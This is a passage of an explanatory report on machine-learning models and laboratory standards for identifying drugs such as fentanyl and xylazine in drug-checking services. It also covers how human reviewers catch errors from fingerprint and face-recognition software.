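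SHAP values show which regions of the spectrum influenced the forest's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. To notice a mistake, a technician has to compare the coloured regions with the known spectrum of the drug. The nearest neighbours come from a separate comparison with the same training data, so they can contradict the forest's prediction but don't explain how the forest reached it.

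Comparing a sample's whole spectrum with those of its neighbours helps most when the target drug makes up much of the powder, and least with traces, when a technician most needs a second opinion. For an opioid mixture without MDA, the most similar MDA samples had a correlation of only 0.61, which supported the forest's negative result. But for a mixture with 6% fluorofentanyl, the neighbours with and without the drug both closely resembled the sample, because the useful evidence was in a few narrow peaks that are hard to see in an ordinary spectrum.

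The study did not test the displays on users. It presents four chosen examples whose answers the researchers already knew, and cites earlier work in which similar displays helped people detect a model's errors. It is still unknown whether a technician with a queue of clients would notice the closer neighbours or simply accept "no MDA".

### A neural network against the technicians

In *Development of a neural network model to predict the presence of fentanyl*, Ti, Grant and colleagues (2023) compared a neural network with technicians at detecting fentanyl. They used 12,684 samples that services in British Columbia checked between August 2018 and January 2021. Each sample had an infrared spectrum, a technician's reading of it and a fentanyl strip result, which served as the reference. The network received only the spectrum, as 1,600 absorbance values. The researchers trained it on 80% of the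 samples and tested it on the rest.

| | Neural network | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Strip-positive samples detected | 97.1% | 64.7% |
| Positive results that the strip supported | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| All results that agreed with the strip | 96.4% | 82.4% |

If the test samples had the same mix as the whole collection, about 1,220 of the roughly 2,540 were positive. The technicians would have missed about 430 of these and raised about five false alarms, while the network would have missed about 35 and raised about 53. The network's fewer misses appear to far outweigh its extra false alarms, because a miss can kill.

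The comparison favors the network, though. During training, the researchers measured each version's accuracy on the test samples and kept the best one, so the final score is somewhat optimistic. The reference was also a strip result rather than a laboratory result, so a network that learned to reproduce the strips' false positives would get credit for them. A technician at the counter has the strip as well as the spectrum, and would have scored 100% in this study by simply repeating the strip result.

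The study gives good reason to think that infrared spectra contain more information about fentanyl than technicians extract from them, but it doesn't show that clients would have received better results. Ti and colleagues suggest that services with a spectrometer might use the network instead of strips, a proposal that needs stronger evidence.

It is unclear how the network detects such small amounts. In 2,117 samples, it correctly reported fentanyl where the technician had not. The test set contains fewer positive samples than that, so the count must include samples the network was trained on. The median estimated fentanyl content was 2.3%, and for at least a quarter of the samples the estimate was zero. If a spectrum contains no measurable fentanyl signal, the network must be using something else to identify the drug.

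The model may have learned what street opioids in British Columbia look like. A mixture of caffeine and mannitol would be a strong clue to fentanyl there, since 90% of supposed heroin samples from the province in an earlier project contained fentanyl. Ti and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the clue would disappear when dealers changed their recipes, and it would not help detect a trace of fentanyl in a stimulant. People who use only stimulants have little tolerance for opioids, so they would be most at risk if a service stopped using fentanyl test strips.

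A later network from the Victoria group used paper-spray mass spectrometry as its reference, so it did not depend on test strips. The only performance figures here are second-hand, from AcademicJobs' *Canada's Opioid Crisis*, a summary on a careers website. It reports that Jai and colleagues (2026) used 10,909 opioid samples to detect para-fluorofentanyl and bromazolam, a benzodiazepine. Where the drug made up less than 5% of the powder, the network detected 79% of samples with bromazolam and 69% of those with para-fluorofentanyl, compared with 35% and 28% for a random forest. If those figures hold up, the older random forests left much of the available information unused, although this network too could be relying on the other substances a drug is usually mixed with.

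### Adding a second instrument

Drug-checking services can also find traces with surface-enhanced Raman spectroscopy, which is more sensitive than infrared absorption. A technician mixes the dissolved drug with gold nanoparticles, which greatly strengthen the light scattered by molecules close to their surface. In *Optimized machine learning approaches to combine surface-enhanced Raman scattering and infrared data*, Martens, Gozdzialski and colleagues (2025) combined this method with infrared spectroscopy to look for xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that can slow breathing dangerously when taken with opioids. Naloxone, the usual antidote to an opioid overdose, does not reverse xylazine's effects.

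They collected 218 opioid samples and again used paper-spray mass spectrometry as the reference. They trained nine models on 168 of the samples, using three kinds of algorithm and three ways of combining the Raman and infrared spectra, and tested them on the other 50, half of which contained xylazine. The best model ran one random forest on each spectrum and averaged their probabilities, weighting Raman 90% and infrared 10%. It correctly classified 22 of the 25 samples without xylazine and 24 of the 25 with it, missing one that contained only 0.79% xylazine.

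With so few samples, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, and the true specificity from about 69% to 97%. The researchers appear to have set the models' thresholds using the same 50 samples, which would make the results look better than they should. Half of the test samples contained xylazine. If only one opioid sample in ten contained it, fewer than half of the positive results would be right at the same error rates.

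The evidence for combining the instruments is even weaker. Adding infrared to the Raman forest produced one more correct detection. In the earlier cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of the training data to test on, the combined forest had an F1 of 0.75 and the Raman forest alone had 0.81. The two scores come from slightly different sets of samples, but they don't suggest that infrared helped. Infrared clearly does add information about the sugars and other bulk ingredients, which a client may also want.

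### Estimating how much fentanyl is there

Most people who bring opioids to a drug-checking service in British Columbia can expect them to contain fentanyl, so knowing how much is more useful to them. The 2026 quantification study used 974 samples that the province's services had sent to the laboratory for training. The reference measurements came from quantitative nuclear magnetic resonance, a laboratory method that measures how much of a compound is present from the signals of its atomic nuclei in a magnetic field.

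Ridge regression, a linear method that limits the weight given to any one part of the spectrum, gave the best fentanyl estimates when fluorofentanyl was absent, but a random forest did better when both drugs were present. The researchers therefore used a screening model to select the estimator for each sample. The combined system had an average error of 3.74 for fentanyl and 1.22 for fluorofentanyl, presumably in percentage points of the sample's weight. Its estimates accounted for 94% and 97% of the variation in the laboratory's values.

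When samples range from very weak to very strong, a model can track the variation well and still be badly wrong about a particular one, which is why the second pair of figures sounds more reassuring than the first. An error of average size would turn a true fentanyl concentration of 8% into a reading of about 4% or 12%. Someone who trusted the 4% reading might use twice the fentanyl they intended. The error may be smaller for weak samples than for strong ones, but a single average doesn't show whether it is. The screening model could add to the error by sending a sample to the wrong estimator.

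*Development and validation of a fentanyl quantification model for drug checking services* says that any use at the point of care should come with a clear account of the uncertainty. A plain-language summary, the BC Centre on Substance Use's *Drug Checking Fentanyl Quantification Model* (2026), calls the model an important tool for services but gives no figure for its error.

### What automation would replace

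One argument for automation is that it could help services reach more people. Slow results, doubtful accuracy and a lack of nearby services discourage people from having their drugs checked, and a small town may not have the money to train a technician. Another argument is that a model gives the same result for the same spectrum every time, whereas a technician's reading near the limit of detection depends on experience and confidence. In Ti and colleagues' comparison, technicians reading spectra missed about a third of the fentanyl that strips found, which supports this second argument.

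The Next Web (2021) reported that the Victoria team planned an interactive kiosk where a computer would guide people through the analysis of their own samples. Dennis Hore, one of the team's chemists, promised guidance without "bias based on their answers to questions". Two years later, in the study of MDA and fluorofentanyl, Hore and his co-authors argued for using people's experience of a drug to guide the analysis.

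A client's report about a drug can be good evidence of whether it contains a sedative, and a model that sees only the spectrum can't use that evidence. But a technician may give the report too much weight, or take it less seriously because of who the client is. A technician who knows the local supply has an advantage over a model trained on last year's samples, especially when a new mixture arrives. The missed MDA powder is a small example. Someone who knew that combination could have corrected the result and reported a gap in the training data.

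Gozdzialski and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved. Clients are often curious about the instruments, and services that communicate openly have more satisfied clients. A wrong result can damage a buyer's relationship with a seller or make people stop trusting the service. Someone also has to explain the limits of a result to the client. None of these reasons requires a person to read the spectrum unaided, which is the step that the evidence for models concerns. Most of the case for technicians concerns the work before and after that step. A sensible division would be to run the model on the spectrum first and have the technician question its result, choose further tests and talk to the client.

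Models would be most useful where test strips work poorly. Services already have cheap, sensitive strips for fentanyl, and strips for xylazine also exist. But fentanyl strips cannot distinguish fentanyl from its close relatives, which differ enormously in potency, and benzodiazepine strips respond poorly to some drugs in that class. If a model could reliably identify the particular drug, services could give clients information that today often requires a mass spectrometer.

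### What services use in 2026

Routine drug checking still relies mainly on library search, test strips and a technician's judgement. Software that estimates proportions is also in everyday use, as Get Your Drugs Tested's warnings to clients show. Trained classifiers have moved somewhat beyond research. The Victoria group has built a program called LEAP for drug-checking services. *Let's Empower All People to Use Spectroscopy*, by Schmidt and Gozdzialski, describes LEAP as using machine learning to reduce the training that new services need. Their workshop taught participants to use it for a guided analysis of a simple mixture. LEAP is therefore the strongest candidate for routine use, but the workshop does not show how many services rely on it or for which drugs.

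The evidence that services routinely use the individual models is weaker. The studies of MDA, fluorofentanyl, fentanyl and xylazine report accuracy on stored data, not results given to clients. The BC Centre on Substance Use's summary does not name any site that uses the quantification model. In January 2026, Canada's Drug Agency judged that most emerging drug-checking technologies were still in research, development or evaluation, with some in field tests. The 18 accuracy studies in its review did not include the two random forests or the fentanyl network, so these models have not yet had the kind of independent appraisal that strips and spectrometers have had.

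## What turns a provisional chemical identification into a confirmed one?

When a drug-checking service sends a sample to a laboratory, analysts measure it in more than one way. They also compare it with a reference standard, an authentic sample of the suspected compound measured under the same conditions. The additional measurements protect against errors peculiar to one instrument, and the standard against a wrong library entry or prediction.

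### Why the second test should work differently

Suppose 2% of samples contain a drug, and two tests each detect it in 90% of those samples and give a false positive on 5% of the rest. A sample that tests positive once has a 27% chance of containing the drug. If the tests make their errors independently, 0.25% of drug-free samples will test positive on both, and two positives raise the chance to 87%.

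Now suppose the same harmless ingredient causes most of the false positives on both tests, so that 4% of drug-free samples test positive twice. If 85% of samples containing the drug also test positive twice, two positives raise the chance that the drug is present to only 30%, barely higher than after the first positive.

Two fentanyl strips from the same lot could give the same wrong result, since an ingredient such as diphenhydramine would probably affect both. An infrared scan would not share that fault because, unlike the strips, it doesn't use an antibody. Different kinds of test can also miss the same substance, as infrared and Raman did with the carfentanil in the Victoria opioid sample. Even two very different instruments will give the same wrong answer if someone has mislabelled the tube.

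### Three categories of technique

SWGDRUG, a scientific working group on the analysis of seized drugs, publishes recommendations for forensic laboratories. The current edition is Version 8.2, and SWGDRUG's *Approved Recommendations* (2024) describes its contents as minimum standards. The scheme sorts techniques by how well they discriminate between compounds. Bojarska, Zajaczkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods for Detection of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*, list the main ones:

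- Category A, the most specific, includes mass spectrometry, infrared and Raman spectroscopy, and nuclear magnetic resonance.
- Category B includes gas and liquid chromatography, thin-layer chromatography and ion mobility spectrometry, which separate compounds or ions by how they move.
- Category C includes colour tests and immunoassays such as fentanyl strips.

Under SWGDRUG's long-standing rule, an analyst who uses a Category A technique must add at least one other technique, from any category. Without a Category A technique, the analyst needs at least three techniques, two of which must be uncorrelated and from Category B. GC–MS combines a Category B technique, gas chromatography, with a Category A technique, mass spectrometry.

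Category A, the top category, describes what a technique can distinguish when it has a clear signal, so it can include infrared even though drug-checking services treat an infrared scan as presumptive. Green and colleagues' comparison of strips and infrared also included Raman, another Category A technique. As Bojarska and colleagues report, Raman was accurate on street samples without fentanyl but missed fentanyl in a large share of the samples that contained it.

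The techniques also have to provide evidence for the same compound. If an infrared scan shows caffeine and a strip is positive for fentanyl, the service has used techniques from Categories A and C, but its only evidence for fentanyl comes from Category C.

### What a New York sample has to pass

In a pilot study that began in November 2021, technicians from New York City's health department checked drugs at syringe service programmes. While a technician was in training, every sample also went to the Center for Forensic Science Research and Education, a laboratory in Pennsylvania. Estrada, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Spectroscopy‐Based Drug Checking Training*, set out the laboratory's criteria.

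The laboratory ran each sample through two instruments, GC–MS and LC/QTOF-MS. LC/QTOF-MS separates compounds in a flowing liquid, then measures the masses of the intact ions and their fragments to several decimal places.

| Criterion | GC–MS | LC/QTOF-MS | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | At least 4 | At least 10 | Random fluctuations in the detector |
| Retention time (how long the compound takes to leave the column) | Within 0.1 minutes of the standard | Within 0.25 minutes of the standard | Compounds that travel at a different speed |
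| Resemblance to the reference spectrum | Match factor of at least 60 | Library score above 90 | Compounds that break into different fragments |
| Mass error | Not used | Below 5 parts per million | Most other molecular formulas |
| Isotope ratio | Not used | Difference below 30 | Compounds with different elements |
| Peak area | Not used | Above 800 | Signals too small to trust |

An analyst also checked the shape of each peak and compared the spectra by eye. The two similarity scores come from different instruments and software, so a cut-off of 60 on one isn't necessarily more lenient than a cut-off of 90 on the other.

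The mass criterion can rule out formulas that differ only slightly in mass. Fentanyl's ion has a mass-to-charge ratio of about 337.227, so a tolerance of 5 parts per million is about 0.0017. Replacing an oxygen atom with a carbon and four hydrogens changes the mass by 0.036, more than 20 times the tolerance. The isotope ratio helps check which elements are present. Bromine, for example, has two common isotopes in nearly equal amounts, so a compound with one bromine atom, such as bromazolam, gives a distinctive pair of peaks.

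The laboratory counted a compound as present only if both instruments identified it. This is a demanding test because the instruments separate and ionise compounds differently. Gas chromatography, unlike liquid chromatography, needs heat, which can destroy an unstable compound. But both instruments then measure mass, and both were used on portions of the same extract, so contamination during extraction could appear in both results.

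Requiring both instruments to agree also increases the number of misses. If each instrument independently detected 95% of the samples containing a drug, both would detect it in only about 90%. Neither instrument can identify a compound that has no reference entry. The laboratory's database for the second instrument covered more than 1,200 compounds, but it might not include a drug that first reached the street last month.

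### Compounds that still look alike

Isomers have the same atoms in a different arrangement, so even a perfect mass measurement can't tell them apart. Fluorofentanyl has three common isomers, which differ only in where a fluorine atom sits on a ring. Their fragments are very similar, so a difference in retention time offers the best chance of distinguishing them. But Bojarska and colleagues warn that fentanyl analogues with the same core can leave a gas chromatography column at the same time.

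One remedy is to record only a few chosen fragments and compare their relative amounts. The review describes work by Gilbert and colleagues, who did this with three ions for each of 18 fentanyl analogues. The ratios varied by 0.3–7.7% between repeated measurements, so a consistently larger difference between two compounds' ratios could distinguish them. The study used laboratory-made substances, and compounds in a street mixture would be harder to distinguish.

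Another remedy is to put an infrared detector at the end of the gas chromatography column. Infrared absorption depends on how the atoms are arranged, so the detector can distinguish isomers whose masses and fragments match. The column separates a trace of fentanyl from the caffeine and sugars that would otherwise hide it in the infrared spectrum.

Mirror-image molecules are even harder to confirm. *An actionable annotation scoring framework for gas chromatography-high-resolution mass spectrometry*, which proposes a way to grade identifications, lists them as a possible exception even at its highest confidence level. For example, the two forms of methamphetamine have very different effects on the brain, but an ordinary chromatography column doesn't separate them.

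### Five levels of confidence

Analysts who look for unknown compounds often can't get a standard, so they need a way to report partial knowledge. In 2014, Schymanski and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for high-resolution mass spectrometry, which measures mass precisely enough to suggest a formula. *AI-Assisted Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scale as follows.

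| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | Match with a reference standard |
| 2a | Probable structure | Unambiguous match with a library or published spectrum |
| 2b | Probable structure | Diagnostic evidence that fits no other structure |
| 3 | Tentative candidates | Evidence for a class or for several possible structures |
| 4 | Molecular formula | Evidence that fits only one formula |
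| 5 | Exact mass | A mass of interest, without a certain formula |

Suppose an analyst finds a compound 15.995 mass units heavier than a known drug. The mass alone puts the identification at Level 5. If the isotopes and fragments allow only one formula, the drug's plus one oxygen atom, the identification reaches Level 4. The oxygen may be in a hydroxyl group on a ring or on a side chain.

A hydroxyl group on a side chain usually breaks away as water when the molecule fragments, while one on an aromatic ring usually doesn't. If the analyst sees little water loss, and the extra mass stays with the fragments that contain the ring, the hydroxyl group is likely on the ring. But it could be at any of several positions there, so the identification is Level 3. Evidence that left only one possible position would justify Level 2b. Only a reference standard with the same retention time and spectrum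 would justify Level 1.

The Pennsylvania laboratory that tested New York's samples built its in-house libraries from reference standards, so a compound that passed all its criteria had evidence at or near Level 1. When nobody sells a reference standard for a new compound, its identification can reach Level 2 at best. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*, a review of chemicals that leach from packaging, reports that analysts in that field often get no further than Level 2 because standards are lacking.

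Researchers disagree about what evidence Level 2 requires. *Updated Guidance for Communicating PFAS Identification Confidence with Ion Mobility Spectrometry*, which concerns persistent fluorinated chemicals, allows predicted values where a library has no measured ones, if the evidence excludes every other structure. Yu and colleagues would not raise a compound's level on predicted retention times or ion-mobility values alone. Their stricter rule seems safer for new drugs, since predictions are least reliable for compounds unlike those used to develop the prediction method. At minimum, a report of "Level 2" should state which values the analyst measured.

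### Estimating the error rate with decoys

An analyst who screens thousands of spectra cannot buy a standard for every match, but can estimate the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted matches that are wrong. This rate equals one minus the positive predictive value for the whole batch.

Target-decoy searching estimates this rate without knowing any of the right answers. The analyst adds one decoy to the library for every real entry. The decoys are artificial spectra or structures that should match nothing in the sample, so any match to one is wrong. If wrong matches fall equally often on real entries and decoys, the number of decoy matches also estimates the number of wrong matches to real entries:

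false discovery rate ≈ decoy matches above the threshold / real-entry matches above the threshold

Suppose 400 spectra match real entries with scores above 0.80, and 20 match decoys. About 20 of the 400 matches to real entries are probably wrong, or 5%. Above 0.90, there might be 250 matches to real entries and 5 to decoys, which gives an error rate of 2%. The analyst chooses the lowest threshold that meets the required error rate, to keep as many matches as possible.

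The method depends on decoys being as likely to be matched as real wrong answers. Protein chemists can make a realistic decoy by reversing a peptide's sequence, but a drug molecule has no sequence to reverse. Its most likely false match is a closely related compound or an isomer, which may score far higher than any decoy. If 15 of those 250 matches were isomers of the true compound, the actual error rate would be at least 6%, while the estimate would still be 2%.

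Even an accurate false discovery rate applies to a batch of matches as a whole, not to each match in it. A match just above the threshold is more likely to be wrong than one far above it. Yu and colleagues add that an estimate holds only for samples like those used to make it, so a rate measured on plant compounds is a poor guide to the rate for street opioids.

### Where structure prediction fits

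A new drug may have no reference spectrum, but its structure may still be in a chemical database. CSI:FingerID uses a mass spectrum to predict a molecular fingerprint, a list of structural features that the compound probably has. It then ranks database structures by how well they match the fingerprint. COSMIC adds a confidence score so an analyst can separate the more dependable identifications from the rest.

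If no database contains the structure, a generative model can propose one. DarkNPS, which Skinnider and colleagues published in 2021, was an early example for designer drugs. It learned from known drugs which new structures clandestine chemists might make.

Newer generators have improved, though from a low base. MassSpecGym, a public benchmark, tests models on molecules that differ structurally from those in the training set. DiffMS ranked the exact structure first for 2.3% of the benchmark's spectra, and *De Novo Molecular Generation from Mass Spectra via Many-Body Enhanced Diffusion* (2026) reports 7.58%. Yu and colleagues cite 23.9% for *MS-GPT* (2026), but call for peer review and independent replication.

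DiffMS and MS-GPT also receive the correct molecular formula, which nobody knows for certain when a new drug arrives. *MARLIN* (Che, Du and Xu, 2026) instead used only the spectrum and the measured mass of the whole molecule. Its model ranked the right structure first in 16.9% of cases on NPLIB1, an easier benchmark whose test molecules resemble the training ones.

Many published scores on the MassSpecGym benchmark are too high. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, found evaluation problems in at least 18 of 26 papers that reported results on it. In one demonstration, they discarded every candidate with the wrong formula and picked at random from the rest. That raised the share of correct first choices from 0.43% to 12.98%, without any analysis of the fragments. A generator called FRIGID had a reported score of 18.29%, but its developers had chosen extra training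 molecules for one component because they resembled the test molecules. A revised evaluation with a different version of that component gave 9.05%.

Ranking a supplied list of candidates is easier than proposing a structure from scratch. In *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5*, Xue, Wu and Zhang (2026) built a system that ranked the correct molecule first for 31.05% of 17,556 test spectra. When they replaced each spectrum with an uninformative average, the system still ranked the correct molecule first 13.75% of the time, so part of its success came from patterns in the candidate lists.

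Xue and colleagues also tested how much the system depended on having similar molecules in its training data. They took 200 molecules with close relatives in that data, removed the relatives and retrained the first stage. The right molecule was then among the top 20 candidates for 62% of the 200, compared with 91% when they removed the same number of other molecules at random. A model may therefore do fairly well on a new fentanyl analogue, which has many known relatives, but the first member of a new drug family would be much harder to identify.

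Running a second program is a poor substitute for a second measurement, because many programs share training data, databases or assumptions about how molecules break apart. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison in which four prediction tools, given the same spectra, all ranked the correct structure outside their top 20 for the same 15 compounds. The spectra of those 15 compounds contained few fragments, so another program would have had no more information to use.

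In another small test, researchers used infrared light to determine the structures of about three dozen fragment ions. Nearly all the structures that three major spectral libraries gave for those fragments were wrong, often because the programs behind two of the libraries ignored reactions that form new rings. Here, too, exposing the errors required a method based on a different physical principle.

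A structure-prediction model is best used to produce a shortlist. If its five leading candidates share a core but differ in the position of one group, and the measured fragments support that core, the analyst can report the core at Level 3. Even a report of "an unidentified fentanyl analogue" may be a useful warning to a client. The shortlist also shows which standard to buy or synthesise first, and a match with that standard can raise the identification to Level 1.

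### Portable instruments and remote experts

Police and hazardous-materials teams need to identify substances on site, but police have jailed people after colour tests that a laboratory later contradicted. Portable spectrometers are more specific than colour tests, but they are less sensitive and have lower resolution than laboratory instruments. *Portable Spectrometers Give On-Site Drug Testing a Boost* (Wilke, 2023) compares the main kinds of portable spectrometer.

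A handheld Raman device can scan a powder through a plastic bag in under a minute, but it can fail on dark or fluorescent samples. Infrared devices must touch the sample, and water can mask the sample's spectrum. Ion mobility spectrometry, which sorts ions by how quickly they drift through a gas, can find traces on a swab in 10 to 30 seconds, but unrelated ions of similar size and weight may drift at similar speeds. Portable GC–MS can separate a mixture, but it takes 4 to 15 minutes and costs more than $50,000.

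Instruments can miss a dangerous drug in a weak mixture. US agencies have seized large numbers of pills that were mostly acetaminophen (paracetamol) with 1% fentanyl or less. A 100-milligram pill of that strength could contain a milligram of fentanyl, and less than two milligrams can kill. The spectroscopist Pauline Leary and the forensic scientist Brooke Kammrath tested instruments whose manufacturers claimed they could detect fentanyl in such pills, and most of the techniques did not perform as claimed.

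Infrared and Raman spectroscopy cannot detect fentanyl at 1%, and acetaminophen has infrared peaks similar to fentanyl's. The acetaminophen also overwhelmed the detector in some portable mass spectrometers. Ion mobility spectrometry could detect the fentanyl, but it is one of the less specific techniques. Bojarska and colleagues suggest using it for a first alarm and following up with a portable mass spectrometer. Kammrath's group is instead developing a field kit that extracts and concentrates the fentanyl before an infrared scan.

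Combining instruments works better on samples that contain more of the drug. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration assembled a kit of portable Raman, infrared and mass spectrometry devices, and at least one of the three detected 81 of 88 active pharmaceutical ingredients. That result doesn't extend to the fentanyl pills, where the Raman and infrared devices would both miss the drug for the same reason.

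When a device returns "unknown" or a doubtful match, the team can send the spectrum to a specialist, a practice called reachback. Mark Hopwood, a former crime laboratory director in Alabama, told Wilke that scientists at the manufacturer of a handheld Raman analyser replied within hours or a day, helped to identify the compound and added it to the library. Hazardous-materials teams commonly use such services to have a trained analyst verify a result or discuss a problem with the data.

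A remote expert may recognise overlapping peaks that the software missed, or reject a high-scoring match that makes no chemical sense. But reachback doesn't independently confirm the result, because the expert is reading the same spectrum. If a pill contains 1% fentanyl and the scan records only acetaminophen, the expert can't find the fentanyl in that scan. The expert may then help most by suggesting an instrument that works differently, or by advising that the sample be held for a laboratory.

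## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

When software searches for a match to a fingerprint or a face, the main check on it is usually a person who accepts or rejects its candidates. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, tested this check on 23 qualified fingerprint examiners during their normal casework. An AFIS, or automated fingerprint identification system, searches a database of prints. The examiners did not know that the cases belonged to an experiment, which matters because people who know they are in a study of bias tend to behave differently.

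### Fingerprint lists in normal casework

Each examiner received 160 latent prints, the partial marks that fingers leave at a scene, all of medium or low quality. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database of just over 3,000 people, for a total of 3,680 lists. The researchers put the true match at or near the top or bottom of about half the lists and left it out of the rest. Different examiners received the same latent print with its match in different places. The examiners had to compare every candidate with the print and call each one an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

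The examiners missed the true match in 27% of the lists that contained it. Its position made little difference to the overall miss rate, which was 26% at the top and bottom of the list and about 30% in between. But the examiners spent longer on the true match when it came first, and they made more errors when they compared prints quickly, especially when the match was lower on the list. Dror and Wertheim point out that this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that comparing quickly caused the errors.

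The examiners made only 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons, but these clustered in the first two positions on the lists. Of the 49, 37 came from lists on which the examiner had reported more than one identification, which could not be right and may have been a misclick. The other 12 came from 12 separate lists, or about one list in 300.

The software put the prints it rated most similar at the top of the list, so examiners might have wrongly identified those prints more often even if they had ignored the ranking. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners also made these errors when the true match was lower on the same list. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because an examiner who had failed to recognise the true match could still have picked the next most similar print.

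A second experiment, with new prints, gives better evidence because the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. The examiners missed more true matches in the shuffled lists. Their 31 false identifications again tended to be near the top, and in the 10-candidate lists, false identifications were more likely after shuffling. Rank itself must have had some effect on these errors. Changing the spread of the displayed scores had a weaker and less consistent effect.

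Dror and Wertheim warn against treating their count of false identifications as an error rate for the profession. A search of prints from 3,000 people turns up few close look-alikes, but police databases can hold tens of millions of prints.

### Telling faces apart and deciding what to say

A reviewer may accept a false match because the two faces look alike to them, or because they are willing to say "same person" on weak evidence. Psychologists who study perceptual decisions use signal detection theory to measure these separately.

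The theory assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity. This impression is stronger on average when both photographs show the same person, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer says "same" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. If *H* is the share of true matches that the reviewer accepts and *F* is the share of false matches that they accept, then:

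*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), is how far apart the two kinds of pair seem to the reviewer, and it is 0 when the reviewer can't tell them apart. The second, the criterion *c*, shows where the reviewer puts the cut-off. It is positive when the reviewer leans towards "different" and negative when the reviewer leans towards "same".

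Someone who accepts 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones has a *d'* of 2 and a criterion of 0. A more cautious reviewer who accepts 69% of true matches and 7% of false ones also has a *d'* of 2, but a criterion of 0.5. The second reviewer accepts fewer than half as many false matches without being any better at comparing faces. Psychologists often call *d'* "sensitivity", but this differs from the sensitivity of a drug test.

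### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues used these measures to test whether people can spot the errors current face recognition software makes. They showed false matches from four commercial algorithms to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of passport-style photographs, chosen using one of the algorithms.

Nine of the pairs showed different people, three from each of three bands of similarity score. An algorithm would accept pairs in the lowest band if its threshold were set for a false match rate of one in 1,000, but reject them at one in 10,000. The middle band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the highest from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The researchers generally took the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so the volunteers saw the hardest cases. The other three pairs showed the same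 person on different days. These were also hard, because they were the true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold.

The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. In the results below, "not sure" counts as "different". The middle acceptance rate was calculated from the published *d'* and criterion.

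| False match rate at which the algorithm would accept the pair | False matches that volunteers accepted | *d'* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The paper's discussion says that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting. Its own figures show a smaller fall, from 91.5% of false matches to 79%, while the share of false matches accepted more than doubled.

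The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches. Each algorithm had scored these pairs above all of its false matches in the test, so it would have accepted them all even at its strictest setting. People would presumably do better on ordinary true matches. The mix of pairs may also have affected the answers. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, and volunteers who sensed this would have been more inclined to answer "different".

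Raising the match threshold removes the lowest-scoring false matches first, leaving the pairs of strangers that the algorithm scores as most alike. These errors are harder for reviewers to catch because people tend to find some of the same faces alike. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) measured this overlap for one neural network. For pairs of different people, the network's similarity scores had a correlation of −0.27 with the share of people who judged the pair correctly. For pairs of the same person, the correlation was 0.56. A reviewer is therefore a partly independent check who shares some of the algorithm's faults.

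A stricter setting still lets through fewer errors overall. In a million comparisons between different people, software set to a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches. At the acceptance rates in the table, reviewers would accept nearly 90 of them. At a rate of one in 100,000, the software produces about 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept two or three. But it is dangerous to assume that reviewers who caught more than 90% of errors at the looser setting will do so at the stricter one.

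The algorithms also differed in how hard their errors were to spot. In the strictest band, *d'* ranged from 1.06 for algorithm C to 1.44 for D. Together with the corresponding criteria, these values imply that volunteers accepted about 29% of C's false matches and 17% of D's. All four algorithms had similar accuracy, so an agency wouldn't notice this difference from benchmark results alone. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider it when choosing software. That seems sensible, but each algorithm supplied only three pairs per band, and one pair of close lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

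In the strictest band, people had a *d'* of 1.24, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 on short versions of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, for which experts helped choose difficult pairs. The software had therefore found strangers who were harder to tell apart than those in the test.

The volunteers saw only the photographs and never learned what the algorithm had decided, so the experiment measures how well people can spot the errors but not automation bias. A reviewer at work usually knows that the software has proposed a match.

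### When reviewers know the machine's answer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how being shown an answer affects people's judgments of whether two faces match. They gave 376 volunteers a paper questionnaire with 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrity photographs. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so half the labels were wrong.

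Volunteers accepted 25% of false matches labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different", compared with 19% when there was no label. For true matches, they accepted 72% of those labelled "same" and 66% of those labelled "different". Volunteers required less resemblance before answering "same" when the label was "same" (criterion 0.05) than when it was "different" (0.27). The labels apparently did not affect how well they could tell the faces apart, as *d'* showed no clear change. Labels from a computer and from a person had almost equal effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer.

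This result counts against an earlier explanation. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that people were generally less accurate when a pair of faces was labelled wrongly than when it was labelled unresolved. They suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, but if so, *d'* should have fallen in the later experiment.

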